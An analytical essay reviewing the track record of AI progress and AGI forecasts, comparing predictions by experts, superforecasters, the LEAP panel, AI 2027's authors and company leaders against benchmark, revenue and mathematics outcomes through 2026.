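AGI could still come much sooner without an accelerating feedback loop. In the first version of his essay, Davidson estimates that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerated after that. A milestone six years away at the old pace would then be two to three years away. Longer timelines for AGI therefore require both a weak feedback loop and one of two other conditions: either AI research is hard to automate, or progress in it leaves out some of the abilities that AGI requires.

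Forecasters can easily count AI's speed-up of research twice if they add it to a recent trend. METR's time horizons have lately doubled every 3.6 months, and AI's help may already account for some of that pace. From GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, the recent trend reaches a work-year of 2,000 hours in May 2028. Doubling the pace again moves the date to July 2027, which makes sense only if AI's contribution will grow well beyond its present level. Forecasters who keep the recent pace are also assuming that AI's contribution will grow. As Cotra points out, AI has to multiply researchers' labour by more and more just to sustain that pace, because discoveries get harder while companies hire no faster than before. If AI's contribution stopped growing and horizons went back to doubling every seven months, they would reach 2,000 hours in December 2029.

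## How accurate have AGI forecasts been?

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But the same forecasters also predict test scores, company revenues and scientific results, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed. In October 2026 Todd reviewed 18 months of them and concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were the least accurate, along with the general public. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had expected progress to be faster than it was.

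Many of the predictions come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists and staff of leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

| Forecaster | Question | Asked | Answer | Outcome |
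|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | When will AI solve a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem? | December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Will AI solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2027? | August–September 2025 | 10% | Yes, in September 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
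| Superforecasters | Will AI reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2022 | 2.3% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Cotra | Longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by September |
| *AI 2027* | Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | April 2025 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Elon Musk | When will AI be smarter than any human? | 2024 | By the end of 2025 | Not by then |

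### The largest misses were in mathematics

Todd reports that 2054 was the median answer of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The LEAP experts did only slightly better. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) puts their median probability at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, which implies even odds around 2037. Their question was also easier to satisfy, because it counted AI that only helped a human mathematician.

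Experts who gave low chances pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and argued that the rest needed new concepts that language models couldn't produce. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Experts who gave high chances often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said that January that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. That problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. His date was only a few months off, although OpenAI's model solved it first.

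One group of forecasters moved its estimate in the wrong direction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for an AI working independently to solve a Millennium problem went from December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026, three months before the solution (*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, Metaculus, 2024). Only 14 to 17 people had answered, and they also had to allow for publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which can take years. A related question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020), drew 230 forecasters and showed a 38% chance in November 2025 that the next solution would come from AI.

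People who worked closely with the tests were surprised too. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who joined the project for its hardest tier, reports that FrontierMath's designers expected models to score no higher than 5% on the first tiers for years. Within months, models scored 10–25%. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the LEAP panel, gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the advance, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

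An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so the Navier–Stokes result alone doesn't prove that the LEAP experts were badly calibrated. The FrontierMath result makes their calibration harder to defend, because only 23% of them had a median forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030, and models passed that score more than four years before then.

### Experts, superforecasters and simple trends

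In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the groups can be compared on the same questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions to resolve, including four on AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

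| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, though experts gave each AI result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about every new technology.

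Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the algorithm either. This is encouraging for forecasters who extrapolate, though the algorithm did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. When a trend speeds up, as AI progress did in 2024, forecasters also have to decide which part of it to extend.

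Todd attributes many of his own errors to often forecasting a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. Progress stayed on the faster trend. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

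People who expected AGI soon did better on benchmarks over the same period. Before and early in 2025, the AI Digest, which runs public forecasting surveys, collected predictions for that year from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI scored their median answers:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
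| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group's forecasts were nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. The group also predicted about half of the companies' actual revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern.

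Superforecasters may have misjudged AI's progress in their own field as well. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a report in which their median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, by 2028. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI had probably matched skilled humans on the test by July 2026. The superforecasters had warned that the test might make AI look better than it is, because its human scores come from a single round in 2024.

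### Time horizons and *AI 2027*

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best measured model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by December, and she raised this a little in case progress had sped up. Extrapolating from METR's four-month doubling time would have given about 46 hours.

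In February, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was very uncertain, but even from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, doubling every 3.6 months would bring the horizon to 36 hours in ten more months. On March 5, Cotra wrote that 24 hours was no longer very plausible and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours by September, matching her original 80th percentile with more than three months left in the year. If the recent trend continues, the horizon will reach roughly 85 hours by the end of December, so her revised guess may prove slightly too high.

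The LEAP panel made a similar error in April and May. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the longest time horizon an AI model would reach at 80% success by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's median of 3 hours and close to the experts' median of 3.4 hours.

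*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predicted and actual time for each quantitative prediction. The scenario, published in April 2025, had an AI company reach a valuation of $500 billion that June, for example. OpenAI reached it in October, six months after publication instead of two, so on that measure progress was about a third as fast as predicted. But OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast.

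AI 2027 has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasters later graded overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario was published 21 months before the start of 2027, and at 65% of the pace those 21 months would become 32, so the events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Later data raised the grade to about 75%, which would put them between August 2027 and December 2028. The group's own estimate in August was 70–90%.

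The group graded its own predictions, and the result depended on the averaging method. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75% in February, a difference as large as the change produced by the next five months of data. A pace somewhat below 100% is also less of a failure than it sounds, because 2027 was the group's most likely year, not its median.

The writer titotal had made a more basic criticism of the model behind the scenario's dates in June 2025. In one version of the model, each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whether today's AI can do tasks that take an hour or a second. titotal objected that the forecast therefore depended very little on what AI could already do, and that the authors hadn't justified the shape of the growth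 curve.

titotal also found that a curve the authors had publicised didn't match their model. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge an error in that graph. At the end of 2025, METR's 80% horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The model's near-term forecast was therefore good, although a single year can't test whether the horizon will shoot upwards later, which was the assumption titotal criticised most.

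### Promises by company leaders

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions, five of which it had settled by September. Four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
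- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Of the five predictions on the site, only one came true: that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Five is far too few to estimate a success rate, particularly since the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions. But the four failures all concern jobs or general ability, while the Olympiad has fixed problems and clear scoring, which makes it the kind of task AI developers find easiest to improve on.

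Todd is more forgiving, suggesting that what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. If the same ratio applied to a promise of AGI in two years, AGI would take two to six years. That is a big extrapolation from short-term promises about products, and Musk's forecast has already missed by more than a minor timing error.

### How AGI dates have moved

Forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, but repeated surveys show how stable they are. The first large survey of AI researchers, in 2016, had 352 respondents and covered 32 milestones. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events and judged them "just right" overall. But AI Impacts reports that in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the same survey series, expected dates for human-level AI moved one to five decades earlier.

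According to 80,000 Hours, the average Metaculus estimate for the arrival of AGI went from 50 years away to five in the four years to 2024. Forecasts ought to change with new evidence, but if they keep changing in the same direction, forecasters could probably have updated sooner.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved two to three years later during 2025, when progress was slower than he had expected. His median for an Automated Coder then moved about two years earlier between the start of 2026 and August, when progress was faster than he had expected. The reversal is reasonable given those changes in pace, and it shows that a year of data can move a forecast of this kind by about two years.

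In a survey of researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Nothing since has refuted this view, because AGI has not clearly arrived and developers have done much more than scale up. The view also doesn't imply a date for AGI, since someone could share it and still expect AGI by 2030 if they thought researchers would soon find the missing methods.

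Surveys may also suffer from selection bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in the field or respond to surveys, which would make the forecast dates too early. But respondents to recent surveys expected AI to gain abilities later than it did, so if this bias exists, something else outweighed it.

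### Why benchmark forecasts are a weak test of AGI forecasts

Accuracy in predicting benchmark scores does not show whose AGI forecasts are most reliable. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st of 413. Cotra came third, according to Epoch AI, but by March 2026 her forecast for that year already looked too low.

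In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions also showed no relationship to views about long-term risks. Only 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. One question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

A predicted date passing without AGI is also less informative than it seems. Suppose one forecaster gives a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and another gives 1%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the first will have given that outcome 85% and the second 99%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.16. Years could pass without much evidence about whether a median of 2029 or 2050 is right.

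Many of the recent errors also share a cause. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, because the experts gave them higher probabilities. But the same improvement in language models produced all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and a single surprise favours the experts by only 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. The errors in the period Todd reviewed are also connected. That period began soon after progress sped up, and anyone who doubted that the new pace would last was wrong on mathematics, programming and time horizons together. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same people would now look too optimistic on all three.

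Economic forecasts have a different record from benchmark forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and publications. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that result was consistent with no bias. More recently, forecasters have underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

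The LEAP panel also underestimated how much work AI would assist with by the end of 2025, even though it overestimated how fast that share would grow. Most of the panel expected about 4%, and the figure was 5.7%. The panel had seen a starting value of 2% for late 2024, so it expected use to double. A later version of the source study implied that the starting value was about 4.1%, which means that use rose by roughly 40%.
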